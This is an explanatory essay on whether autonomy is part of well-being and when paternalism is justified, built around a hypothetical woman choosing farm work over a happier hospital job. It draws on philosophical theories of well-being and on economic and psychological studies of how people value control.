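# Autonomy as a part of well-being, and whether people should be protected from choices that cost them happiness

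## What do well-being, happiness, autonomy and paternalism mean?

A person has autonomy when they run their own life by their own judgement and values, with real options and without being controlled by someone else. Many people want to make their own choices even when someone else's choice would leave them happier, and philosophers disagree about what this shows. Some conclude that autonomy is itself part of what makes a life good for the person living it. Others value it only because it tends to bring happiness, and still others think people have a duty to let one another choose, whatever the results. The disagreement matters in practice whenever someone can protect another person from a bad choice, as parents, doctors, legislators and now the builders of AI assistants can.

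Suppose that Ana, who is forty-one, keeps the accounts of a hospital. Her job is permanent, the pension is good and she likes her colleagues, but she wants to leave and rent a small farm two hours away. She has spent two summers working on a similar farm, she has gone through the figures, and nobody depends on her income. Her friends of twenty years correctly predict that she will be less happy there. If she goes, then for the rest of her life she will be more tired, more worried and lonelier than she would have been at the hospital, and she will rate her life lower when asked. Ana has heard her friends out and thinks they may well be right, but she still wants to go because she wants to make her living from work that she directs herself.

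Because the prediction is correct, nobody can defend Ana by claiming that she knows best what will make her happy. But the prediction is only about happiness, so it doesn't settle whether she would be worse off.

### Well-being and happiness

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but may or may not be good for the giver. Philosophers who ask about well-being also want to know what is good for a person in itself. A salary is good for someone because of what it buys, so it isn't part of their well-being in this sense, although something they buy with it might be.

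Philosophers have used "happiness" to mean either a life that goes well or a state of mind, such as feeling good or being satisfied with one's life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). Calling someone happy in the first sense is a value judgement. Two historians who agree on every fact about Genghis Khan's moods could still disagree about whether he had a happy life, if one thinks that what matters is getting what you want and the other thinks that an evil life is a poor one however successful. In Ana's case, "happiness" should mean only the state of mind. If it meant a life that goes well, her friends could not be right about her happiness without having already settled whether the farm would be bad for her.

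Accounts of happiness differ on which state of mind it is. Candidates include a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and a person's general emotional condition. A person can be happy in one of these senses but not another, since a suffering artist may be wholeheartedly satisfied with her life as a whole. The prediction about Ana covers all of these senses.

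Surveys of subjective well-being record people's own ratings of their happiness or life satisfaction. The name is a little misleading, because these ratings measure well-being only according to some theories of what well-being is. A cancer patient who has come to see his life differently may report more satisfaction with it than before the diagnosis and still believe that he is worse off, without being mistaken about either.

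### Three theories of well-being

Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) distinguishes three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and most philosophers still use this division.

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse for the person living it. In the simplest version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. A hedonist would ask which of Ana's two possible lives would feel better to live. Her friends have already answered that question, so on this view the farm is bad for her. Parfit also describes a variant that ranks experiences by which of them the person would rather have. Near the end of his life, Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused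 euphoria. On this variant, thinking in torment was better for him, though it was less pleasant. For Ana, the question would be whether, knowing how both lives would feel, she prefers the tired evenings to the comfortable ones.

According to desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The desire must actually be fulfilled; falsely believing that it has been is not enough. Ana wants the farm, so getting it makes her life better in that respect, even if it makes her miserable. But she also wants savings and evenings with her friends, so a desire theorist would ask which life gives her more of what she wants, with stronger desires counting for more.

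The theory needs refining before it can answer. Suppose you meet a sick stranger, hope that he recovers and never hear of him again. If he does recover, it is hard to believe that your own life has gone better, so Parfit considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life. Adding up desires one by one also causes problems. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with a drug that brings no pleasure but gives you, every morning, an overwhelming desire for another dose, and then supplies the doses free for life. You would fulfil thousands of strong desires, but almost nobody would say that you had benefited. Parfit therefore prefers to count "global" desires, which are about the shape of a whole life or a large part of one. Ana's wish to live by work that she directs is a global desire.

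Someone who faces a choice as large as Ana's might be glad of her decision whichever way she went. Parfit proposes comparing the strength of the preferences she would have in each life. If Ana would be mildly glad to have stayed but very glad to have left, then on his view leaving is better for her. Her friends could still be right that she would be less happy if she left, because a person can be very glad of a choice that made her less happy.

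Objective-list theorists think that several things are good for a person whatever their attitude to them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities, rational activity, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity. He doesn't name autonomy as a good, though several of the bad things are ways of violating it. Other theorists do list autonomy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being describes it as the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself. An objective-list theorist would ask what each of Ana's lives contains. The farm might offer more self-direction and new skills, and the hospital more friendship and more pleasure, which can also be on the list. Which life is better for her depends on what is on the list and how much weight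 each item has.

Desire theorists and objective-list theorists often agree about what is good for a person but disagree about why. Both can say that deception is bad for you, but a desire theorist thinks it is bad because you want not to be deceived, whereas an objective-list theorist thinks you want to avoid it because it is bad. Similarly, a desire theorist can say that autonomy is good for Ana, but only because she wants to choose for herself. Parfit ends by sketching a composite view, on which what is good for someone is to have things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting them, and neither the having nor the wanting is enough alone. On that view, Ana's attitude to her self-directed work would matter as much as the work.

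### Senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" first described cities and states that governed themselves, and English writers began applying it to individuals only in the nineteenth century. It has since taken on several meanings, four of which Darwall (2006) distinguishes in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*. People have personal autonomy when they determine their conduct by the values they cherish most. Moral autonomy is choosing in accord with one's own moral convictions, and rational autonomy is acting on what one believes to be the weightiest reasons. Agential autonomy is much less demanding, since it requires only that behaviour be a genuine action of the person's own, such as signing a letter, rather than a reflex such as sneezing.

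A person can act with one of these kinds of autonomy but not another. Suppose Ana became convinced that the weightiest reasons favoured the hospital, but went to the farm anyway because it stood for what she cares about most. She would have acted with personal autonomy but without rational autonomy. If she later refused to use a pesticide that she thought it wrong to use, that would be moral autonomy. (Many writers use "moral autonomy" for something different, Immanuel Kant's idea of a will that is a law to itself.) Darwall adds that a person can have the capacity for any of the four kinds and fail to exercise it.

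When Ana's friends wonder whether to stop her, the kind of autonomy at issue is personal autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), philosophers usually require two things of an autonomous person. She must be competent, with capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and the desires she acts on must be authentically hers. Some theorists also require external conditions, such as a decent range of options. On their view, a woman who wanted a farm in a country that forbade women to rent land would lack some autonomy even if her judgement were clear.

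This makes autonomy different from freedom, at least in the usual sense of an absence of obstacles. If a sect had groomed someone since childhood to want a farm, she might meet no obstacles to getting one, but it would still be doubtful whether the desire was her own. Autonomy also comes in degrees. Hardly anyone is perfectly independent and self-aware, but most adults pass the lower threshold of being able to think about their options and speak for themselves, and Ana passes it easily.

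### Three claims about the value of autonomy

People who say that autonomy matters may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

They may mean that autonomy is a means to happiness. People tend to know what will please them, and many enjoy deciding. A strict hedonist can accept this, but as Darwall points out, the value then lies entirely in the pleasure, whether or not it came from autonomy. The claim fails in Ana's case because her choice will make her less happy. At most, it could support a general policy of leaving people alone, because friends are usually worse than Ana's at predicting what will make someone happy.

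Or they may mean that autonomy is a component of well-being, meaning that it makes a life better in itself, apart from any happiness it brings. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill seems to have held this view. If it is correct, Ana's life on the farm is better in one way because she chose it. She could still be worse off overall, since the loss of happiness could be larger than this gain.

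The remaining claim is that autonomy demands respect, so a person's choices bind others whether or not they serve that person's well-being. Darwall illustrates this with parents who want their daughter to eat broccoli. While she is small, they may properly be guided by her welfare alone. Suppose she moves back in with them in middle age. They weigh everything that is good for her, including how much deciding for herself adds to her well-being, and conclude that she would still be better off if they pressed her to eat it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but even if they were right, he would object that they had failed to recognise her authority to make the decision.

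Respecting autonomy is also different from trying to produce as much of it as possible. Suppose that interfering with Ana would shock someone else out of interfering with Carl in exactly the same way. If autonomy were only a good to be promoted, you would have no reason on balance to leave Ana alone, because one interference would happen either way. Respect for autonomy gives you a reason not to interfere with her yourself.

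The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* names two views of why others might have to honour a person's autonomous choice. On the "benefit view", they should honour it because doing so does good, and on the "authority view", because the person is entitled to decide. The authority view is more common among philosophers.

None of the three claims entails another. Someone could be a hedonist about well-being and still hold that Ana's friends have no right to stop her. Someone could also think that autonomy is part of well-being and that her friends may override it whenever enough happiness is at stake. So a preference for making one's own choices, by itself, is hard to interpret. When Ana says that the decision is hers, she may be describing what would be good for her or telling her friends not to interfere.

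### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because whoever does it believes it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

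Suppose the landowner's letter offering Ana the lease arrives while she is away, and her friend Marta, who is minding the flat, hides it until the offer lapses. Marta clearly interferes with Ana by withholding information Ana has a right to. She also acts without Ana's consent, which is enough even though Ana, not knowing about the letter, never objected. Marta's act is paternalistic because she did it for Ana's own good. If she had hidden the letter because she wanted the farm for herself, the same act would not have been paternalistic.

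It is less clear whether other cases count as paternalism. A landowner might refuse to rent the farm to Ana because he thinks she would be unhappy there. His motive is paternalistic, but she had no claim to his land, and it is doubtful that he has interfered with her liberty. Telling Ana the prediction leaves the choice with her, but Darwall would count it as paternalism to keep urging an adult over her protests.

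Soft paternalists would interfere only where a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. The test in Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) is whether the person chose the action "in a substantially voluntary way". Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because they share no language, a soft paternalist would hold him back by force long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go. Hard paternalists would, at least sometimes, interfere with informed and voluntary choices too, and might keep holding him back.

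Marta's paternalism is soft if she has discovered that the farm's well is contaminated and keeps the letter back for a day until she can tell Ana. It is hard if Ana already knows everything relevant and Marta hides the letter for good.

Some writers also draw a separate distinction between weak and strong paternalism. Weak paternalists would interfere when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends, and strong paternalists would interfere with the ends as well. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but voluntarily leaves the seatbelt off, knowing the risks, a weak paternalist could make the driver wear it but a soft paternalist could not. Ana is not moving to the farm to be happier, so her friends cannot object that she has picked a poor means to her end. If they stop her to make her happier, they are overruling what she wants from her life.

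## Do people give up happiness to keep control, and does control make them happy?

Ana wants the farm even though she thinks her friends are probably right that she will be less happy there. Economists have used surveys to find out how often people choose what they expect will make them less happy, and laboratory games to find out whether people will pay to keep control of a decision. Many people do both, though they usually give up only a modest amount. Whether control then makes them happier depends on what counts as control and on what there is to decide.

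### Choosing against one's own predicted happiness

Economists often use survey answers about happiness to infer what people want. This is valid only if people choose whatever they think will make them happiest. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this assumption on 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults surveyed by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. The study used thirteen scenarios, each with two options. Most respondents said both which option would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

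One scenario from Benjamin and colleagues describes two new jobs that differ mainly in hours and pay. The first pays $80,000 a year and has reasonable hours, which allow about 7.5 hours of sleep on an average work night. The second pays $140,000 but requires unusual hours and allows only around 6 hours of sleep.

In Denver, 87 percent of respondents chose the job they expected to make them happier. Another 12 percent expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 percent did the opposite. The pattern was the same in the telephone sample (7 percent against 1) and among the students (23 percent against 1). Careless answering alone would be unlikely to produce such lopsided results.

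Across all the scenarios, respondents chose the option they predicted would give them higher subjective well-being 83 percent of the time. They did this most often when little was at stake. When the choice was between a free slice of apple and a free slice of orange, only 5 percent of the students who expected one to make them happier chose the other. When it was between two summer internships, 38 percent did. Most of these students expected to be happier doing work they were passionate about, but chose a boring internship that would help them get a job.

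When the students were asked afterwards about any such choices they might have made, only 7 percent called them a mistake, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. A single question understates how many people would give up some happiness for something else. Some of the Denver patients chose between painting in a style that would make them famous after their death and one that would earn more now, with the income set at three levels. An average of 12 percent chose against their predicted happiness at each level, but 22 percent did so at at least one level.

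To find out what people were choosing instead, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to rate each option on eleven other aspects of life, including their sense of purpose, their family's happiness, their social status and their control over their own lives. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each rating was associated with choice, holding the others constant. One more point of predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a shift of 0.46 points on the six-point scale of choice. The next largest figure was 0.12, for sense of purpose, followed by 0.08 each for family happiness and control over one's life.

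So control had some effect of its own on the students' choices, but much less than happiness, by far the best single predictor. Happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 percent. The other aspects added more in some of the larger decisions, such as the one about internships, where the figure rose from 24 percent to 37 percent. Control itself had a statistically significant effect in only three of the ten scenarios the students saw.

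The survey supports the claim that people want to be in charge of their lives, which is close to Ana's reason for wanting the farm. It doesn't show how much they would mind if somebody else picked the farm for them, because the respondent makes the decision in every scenario. When a student rated "control over your life", she was predicting what her life would be like after the decision, and she might have expected a higher salary to give her more control.

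A pilot question at the end of a repeat survey came a little closer. Students compared two worlds, one with the political and economic freedoms that women have gained in recent decades and one without them. Some students chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, and significantly more of them chose the freer world than the other one. But some may have chosen the freer world because they thought it was fairer to women in general, in which case their choice would be little evidence of what they thought was good for themselves.

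### How highly people rank freedom and control

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues; working paper 2012, journal version 2014) reports a larger survey, which covered 136 aspects of well-being and more than 4,600 American internet users. Respondents imagined making a personal choice between two options that would differ in only a few respects over the next four years. For instance, one option might make their health slightly better and the other their social life much better. The researchers varied the aspects and the size of the differences at random to estimate how much weight people gave to each aspect.

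Happiness, life satisfaction and health were among the aspects with the largest weights. Several less commonly measured aspects weighed at least as much, including having options and the freedom to choose among them. Others concerned family, security, and living a moral and meaningful life. When respondents voted on imaginary policies that would affect everyone in the country, they also gave a large weight to political rights.

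Freedom is less prominent in a later survey. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had people rate 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then choose between small improvements, of one to eight points, in two aspects at a time. The researchers assume that a person picks the improvement she values more, and that an improvement's value to her is the number of points multiplied by the value she places on each point. So if she would rather gain 3 points of control over her life than 6 points of happiness, she values a point of control more than twice as highly as a point of happiness.

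Their main estimates come from 574,282 such choices by 896 people. Parents valued a point of improvement in "your children's health" about 67 times as much as a point in the average aspect. Respondents valued the standard measures of happiness and life satisfaction at about 1.6 to 2 times the average. In slides for a conference talk, Benjamin and colleagues listed the ten aspects with the highest values. All ten concern family or other people close to the respondent. None is about the respondent's own freedom or control, though "your ability to protect your loved ones" comes closest. The researchers also sorted the 126 aspects into fifteen groups, such as health, money, relationships and status, with no separate group for freedom or control.

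Benjamin and colleagues worded their conclusions differently in two abstracts of the paper. In one, they suggest that current theories may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. In the other, they say that these are important, but that people care first about family, money and health. The only freedom either abstract mentions is financial freedom.

The later survey measured marginal values, meaning how much someone wants a little more of a thing given how much she already has, so its results don't show that people care little about running their own lives. For many aspects, Benjamin and colleagues found that people who had less of the aspect valued an extra point of it more. Most adults already make most of their own decisions, so they might give up very little for a bit more control and still give up a great deal to avoid losing what they have. None of these questions involved imagining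 that someone else had taken over.

The answers are also hypothetical. In the earlier paper, Benjamin and colleagues call the assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong". They still prefer it to relying on experts' opinions about what matters, which they regard as paternalistic. For the 2025 survey, they checked how far people might be answering to look good, since few would admit to caring more about status than about their children. Aspects differ in how embarrassing they would be to want, but these differences explained only 15 percent of the variation in the average weights. However, the respondents, who were workers on a website for small paid tasks, were not a representative sample.

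### What people pay to keep a decision

Experiments with real money avoid the problem of hypothetical answers and can separate the value of making a decision from the value of its outcome. Ferreira et al. write in *Freedom counts* that economists usually assume freedom of choice has only instrumental value, meaning that an extra option is worth having only if it leads to a better choice. On this assumption, nobody should pay to make a decision that someone else would make equally well.

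Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In the first stage of their experiment, one participant, the principal, has the right to make a decision that affects her own earnings and those of another participant, the agent. Whoever makes the decision chooses between two versions of a project and decides how much effort to put in. Effort here means money spent to raise the project's chance of success.

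The principal sets the lowest effort at which she would let the agent make the decision. The agent commits to an effort without knowing this minimum. If the agent's effort reaches the minimum, the agent decides, and otherwise the principal does.

It is in her interest to name her true minimum, because with a higher one she would sometimes keep a decision she would rather have passed on, and with a lower one she would sometimes lose a decision she would rather have kept. At her minimum, she must therefore be indifferent between deciding for herself and letting the agent decide. Each option amounts to a lottery, with a known chance of known payments to both people.

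In the second stage, the same person sees these two lotteries again, but this time no decision comes with them. For each one, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. If she had cared only about the payments and the risks, she would give both lotteries the same price, because she was indifferent between them before. On average, participants set a 16.7 percent higher price on the lottery that came from letting the agent decide.

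Suppose a principal values the lottery from deciding for herself at 100 points. If she matches the average, she values the lottery from letting the agent decide at about 117. Yet in the first stage, when only the 100-point lottery came with the right to decide, she thought the two equally good. The right to decide must have made up the difference. Her attitude to risk can't explain it, because she faced the same risks in both stages. Neither can her feelings about the agent's earnings, since those were part of the lotteries too.

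This experiment shows that people value making decisions beyond the money those decisions bring, which is what economists mean when they call the value intrinsic. They may still value it only for the sake of happiness, because a hedonist could say that participants paid to feel better, either because they enjoy deciding or because they dislike having someone else decide for them.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to find out why people value decision rights for their own sake. People might like choosing, like having power over another person, or want to avoid depending on another person. They found that only the last motive, self-reliance, was significant. This fits the part of autonomy that is freedom from another's control better than the part that is using one's own judgement, because someone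 who mainly wants to avoid depending on others might be content to leave a decision to a coin toss.

Other experiments measure the control premium more directly, as the expected payoff a person gives up to keep control of a decision. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants who cared only about earnings would bet on the answer they thought more likely to be right. Judging by their reported beliefs, this would have meant betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control.

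The participants in *The intrinsic value of choice* were slightly overconfident about their own ability, but this doesn't fully explain why they kept control. Even by their own estimates of their accuracy, they handed over too few decisions to maximise their earnings, both when they stood to win money and when they stood to lose it. They also seemed to know this, which suggests that they were giving up money for control on purpose.

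People will give up only so much to keep control, and they let go of it when somebody else would do the job much better. According to *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, people generally prefer control when they feel capable and the options are good. In Miller's 1980 experiment, participants could avoid painful electric shocks by reacting quickly enough. They wanted control if they thought they were fast enough, and otherwise they handed it to a faster partner. Similarly, the principal in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's game can always name an effort at which she would let the agent decide.

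The amounts at stake in these games are small. A person who gives up a sixth of an afternoon's winnings to make her own decision has shown very little about whether she would give up a sixth of her happiness for life, which is closer to what Ana is proposing. The games make it plausible that people like Ana exist, but we can't learn from them how common such people are.

### Does having control make people happier?

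If autonomy reliably made people happy, a hedonist could explain most of this behaviour. People would make sacrifices for control because it usually feels good, and Ana would be an exception. The strongest claims for a connection come from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they argue that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence, and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). In their view, people do badly when any of these needs goes unmet, whether or not they say they want it.

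Deci and Ryan call a person autonomous when she acts willingly and endorses what she is doing. She lacks autonomy when she acts under pressure, whether from other people or from her own guilt. Autonomy in this sense is different from making decisions alone or having many options. A patient who gladly leaves the choice of treatment to her doctor is autonomous, while one who decides for herself only because she would be ashamed to ask for advice is not.

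*Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this kind of autonomy matters only in individualist cultures. The researchers asked students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices, some of which put the group before the individual. In all four countries, students who followed such practices because they believed in them reported higher well-being than those who did so because of pressure.

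The finding is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who is already happy may find it easier to endorse what she does. It is also little help in judging paternalism. If Ana's friends kept her at the hospital and she later endorsed her work there, this measure would count her work as autonomous, even though somebody else had made the decision. But if she stayed on resentfully, the theory predicts that she would suffer for it.

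Fischer and Boer (2011) compared countries in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being: Money or Autonomy?*, a meta-analysis of 420,599 people in 63 societies. They measured how free people were from anxiety, burnout and general distress, and found that a country's individualism predicted this more consistently than its wealth did. Wealth seemed to help only by making countries more individualist. But the study used individualism as its measure of autonomy, and Chirkov and colleagues distinguish the two. Individualist countries also differ from others in many other ways, and a comparison between countries can't separate the effects of them all.

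Studies disagree about whether people are happier where they have more legal and political freedom. *Does legal freedom satisfy?* reviews several of them. In an early study, Diener and colleagues found that people were happier and more satisfied with their lives in countries with stronger civil rights. Altindag and Xu found this only in rich countries, while Veenhoven found no significant relation between happiness and either political or personal freedom in the 1990s. Welsch found that the effect of civil rights was no longer significant once he accounted for income, which suggests that rights may help mainly by making countries richer.

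The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a different kind of test, because governments restricted people's freedom suddenly and for reasons unrelated to their life satisfaction. Windsteiger and colleagues found that the restrictions lowered life satisfaction more among people who placed a higher value on freedom of choice. This is some evidence that losing freedom lowers life satisfaction, and that the effect is much larger for some people than for others, so a population average would be a poor guide to someone like Ana.

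Other researchers have studied whether people can have too many options. In the best-known experiment (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000, *When Choice Is Demotivating*), shoppers came across a display of either 6 or 24 jams. About 30 percent of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with about 3 percent of those who stopped at the large one. Psychologists call this effect choice overload.

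Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, although the results varied widely. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation in *Choice Overload*, another meta-analysis, and found that extra options do more harm when they are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult (because of time pressure, for example), and when people are unsure what they want.

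More options don't necessarily mean more autonomy, though. A shopper choosing among six jams is deciding for herself just as much as one choosing among twenty-four. The research on choice overload therefore counts against the idea that people always benefit from more options, but it isn't evidence that they would be happier if somebody else chose for them.

*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) suggests that having control over a terrible decision can make people feel worse. It studied American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents had usually made the decision, whereas in France the doctors had normally made it unless the parents objected. The American parents expressed more negative feelings about what had happened.

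The two groups lived in different countries with different attitudes to medicine, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference. But Botti and colleagues also ran three laboratory studies in which people imagined being the parents. Those who imagined making the decision themselves felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making the same decision, because they felt personally responsible for the death. They were still unwilling to give up the choice.

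These studies are the closest to Ana's situation. In most of the research on control and happiness, the two go together, so it is hard to know which people want. In these studies control didn't go with happiness, and people still wanted to decide. Their unwillingness to give up the decision is also a reason not to generalise from Miller's experiment with electric shocks, where participants gave up control quite readily if their partner was faster. A faster partner could prevent more pain, but no doctor could offer the parents a good outcome. Parents may also feel more strongly that the decision is theirs than participants do about pressing a button.

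### What choices cannot reveal

Larger stakes and more realistic decisions would improve the experiments, but people's choices still couldn't show how they would feel if the choice were taken away from them. This is because making a choice can itself affect people, through emotions such as guilt, pride and anxiety, as Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*.

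An economist cannot learn from Ana's choices how bad it would be for her to be overruled without being asked, which is the case that matters for paternalism. Suppose her friends kept her at the hospital. He could ask her to choose between the hospital and the farm, but then she would be choosing. He could ask whether she would rather decide for herself or leave it to her friends, but if she left it to them, they would be acting with her permission, and she might feel quite differently about that than about being overruled. The principals in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's experiment also gave permission, since the agent could take over only on terms they had set. To learn how people feel about being overruled, researchers have to ask them, or compare people whom others have overruled with people who made their own decisions, as Botti and colleagues did.

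Even a perfect measure of how much people value control would not show whether control is good for them, because people can value things that do them no good. They can also be wrong about what will make them happy, so some people who appear to give up happiness for control may not be giving any up.

How to interpret this evidence also depends on one's theory of well-being. If a participant gives up earnings to keep control of a decision, a desire theorist would normally consider her better off for keeping it, while a hedonist would first ask how keeping it made her feel. An objective-list theorist wouldn't base the case for autonomy on how many people will pay for it.

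Or the participant may not have been thinking about her own good. Like the grown-up daughter in Darwall's broccoli example, she may believe that the decision is hers to make. An experimenter would record the same premium in either case.

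## Why might choosing for oneself be good for a person even when it lowers happiness?

People's willingness to pay for control doesn't show that control is good for them, so philosophers who think it is need another argument. They usually describe two lives that differ in how far the person runs their own affairs but are otherwise as similar as possible, and ask which is better for the person living it. They need to show only that Ana's life would be better in one respect if she chose it herself, not that she would be better off overall on the farm.

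### Using one's own judgement

The best-known argument comes from Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). He calls individuality one of the elements of well-being, and by individuality he means, roughly, living by one's own judgement and character instead of copying other people. His argument goes like this:

1. People exercise their powers of perception, judgement and moral preference only when they make a choice. Someone who does a thing because it is the custom makes no choice.
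2. Like muscles, these powers improve only with use.
3. Having well-developed powers of this kind is a large part of what it is for a human being to live well.
4. So people who choose for themselves have something good that they would lack if others guided them, even if the others guided them well.

Mill admits that others might guide a man along a good path and keep him from harm without his using any judgement. He then asks what the man's "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

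This defence of Ana's choice has a gap. The value seems to lie in the powers that choosing develops, and Ana has been exercising hers for decades. Her judgement wouldn't weaken if her friends overruled her once. Mill does say that people use these powers more when they decide more of their conduct for themselves, and Ana is deciding how to spend most of her waking hours. Still, his argument shows more clearly that a life with very little choice is a poor one than what someone loses when others take a single decision from her.

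It is also unclear whether "worth as a human being" is good for the person who has it. In *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, Heathwood (2014) describes someone with an amazing talent for basketball who finds the game boring. Playing it brilliantly makes her life excellent in a way, but she gets nothing out of it. Mill needs a reason to think that developed judgement benefits the person who has it, unlike this talent. He says people become more valuable to themselves as they develop their individuality, but that mostly repeats the third premise.

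Mill also argues that people differ so much in what pleases and pains them that they won't get their fair share of happiness if they all live alike. He points out that a man can't get a pair of boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and lives are harder to fit than boots. This argument doesn't help Ana's case, because her friends have correctly judged what would make her happy.

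Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who works on human excellence, argues that if it is good to be active and effective, it is good to choose from real options, whether or not choosing trains one's powers. Wall quotes the main step in *Autonomy and Options*, which is that someone who chooses among several options both brings one about and blocks the others. If Ana picks the farm, she makes it true that she farms and also that she doesn't keep the hospital's accounts. If the hospital had closed and the farm were the only work she could get, she could take credit only for the farming.

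This argument applies to single decisions, which makes it more useful to Ana than Mill's. But if blocking options were all that mattered, picking one ice cream out of thirty would have great value, so Hurka needs to say which options count. His book is called *Perfectionism*, and the argument suits a theory of what makes a life excellent. Wall points out that some writers treat autonomy as an excellence of that sort, which could make a life more admirable without making it better for the person living it. Like Mill, Hurka needs a further premise to show that what makes a life more admirable also makes it better for that person.

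### Getting what one would have chosen

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished getting what one would choose from being in control. In Wall's retelling, an imagined person gets what he would have chosen, and gets it because he would have chosen it, but has no control over whether he gets it.

Suppose Ana has a rich uncle who understands her perfectly. He sees that she would pick the farm over her job at the hospital, so he ends that job and settles her on the farm without asking her. If she would have picked the hospital, he would have left her there. She ends up with the same work, the same friends and the same happiness as if she had decided for herself.

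Wall thinks a life like this is deficient because the person can't shape it, even if it matches his values. If he is right, Ana's life has to match her values because of her own choices. Sen's case is useful because it removes the usual complaints about losing control, since the uncle makes no mistakes and Ana isn't stuck with a life she dislikes.

Wall's second example involves nobody like the uncle, whose arrogance might be all we are reacting to in the first. You believe you have several options, think them over and choose the best, and then learn that it was the only one you had. Nobody interfered with you, and you did exactly what you would have done anyway, but Wall expects you to feel that your choice lacked something significant.

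Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, turns this kind of comparison into a general test. On his account, a person's life contains autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options and her choices reflect value judgements that she has thought about at least once. His argument is short:

1. Two lives could be equal in pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge although one of them contained more autonomy.
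2. The life with more autonomy would be better for the person living it.
3. Since the two lives are equal in the other goods, the best explanation is that autonomy is itself a component of well-being.

Critics of the first premise say that extra autonomy always brings extra pleasure, achievement or some other good on the list. Hooker answers that people who choose for themselves also miss pleasures, ruin friendships and fail at projects, so a more autonomous life can easily equal a less autonomous one in the other goods. This seems right, but the argument then depends mostly on the second premise, for which Hooker relies on his impression that the more autonomous life "seems better".

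To find out what we really think is good for people, Hooker also asks whether we feel sorry for those who lack it. He thinks we do feel sorry for people whose lives lack autonomy, unless they have more of some other good to make up for it. But if Ana's friends block her, she will have more happiness to make up for the lost autonomy, so our sympathy is a poor guide to her case. Besides, sympathy could show only what we believe about well-being, and we might be wrong.

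### Choosing once and going on choosing

There are two ways to understand an autonomous life, which Wall takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A life might count as autonomous because the person autonomously chose it, or only if she goes on making her own decisions about how to live. Mill discussed a case in which the two come apart. He thought that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely, yet he also described those marriages as chains. If he was right about both, the women had autonomously chosen their lives but weren't living autonomously. (Wall accepts that the women chose freely only for the sake of argument.)

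Suppose Ana's lease obliged her to farm exactly as the landowner directed for thirty years, with no right to leave. If autonomy only requires choosing a life, she would be autonomous for all thirty years because she signed the lease. If it requires her to go on choosing, she would lose most of her autonomy on the day she signed. Wall prefers the second reading when the subject is well-being. If autonomy is good for Ana, thirty years without it must make her life worse in some way, and the first reading can't account for that.

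Autonomous people can still give up some options, since making binding commitments is one of the main ways people run their own lives. An equal marriage closes off some possibilities but leaves both partners plenty to decide, so Wall can allow it while still counting the thirty-year lease as a serious loss.

On Wall's view, autonomy belongs on the objective list, though a person may gain more from it if she values it. It is also "adverbial", meaning that it lies in how someone pursues other things. Few people set out to be autonomous. Ana, for example, sets out to farm, and her autonomy would lie in how she came to farming and how she went on with it.

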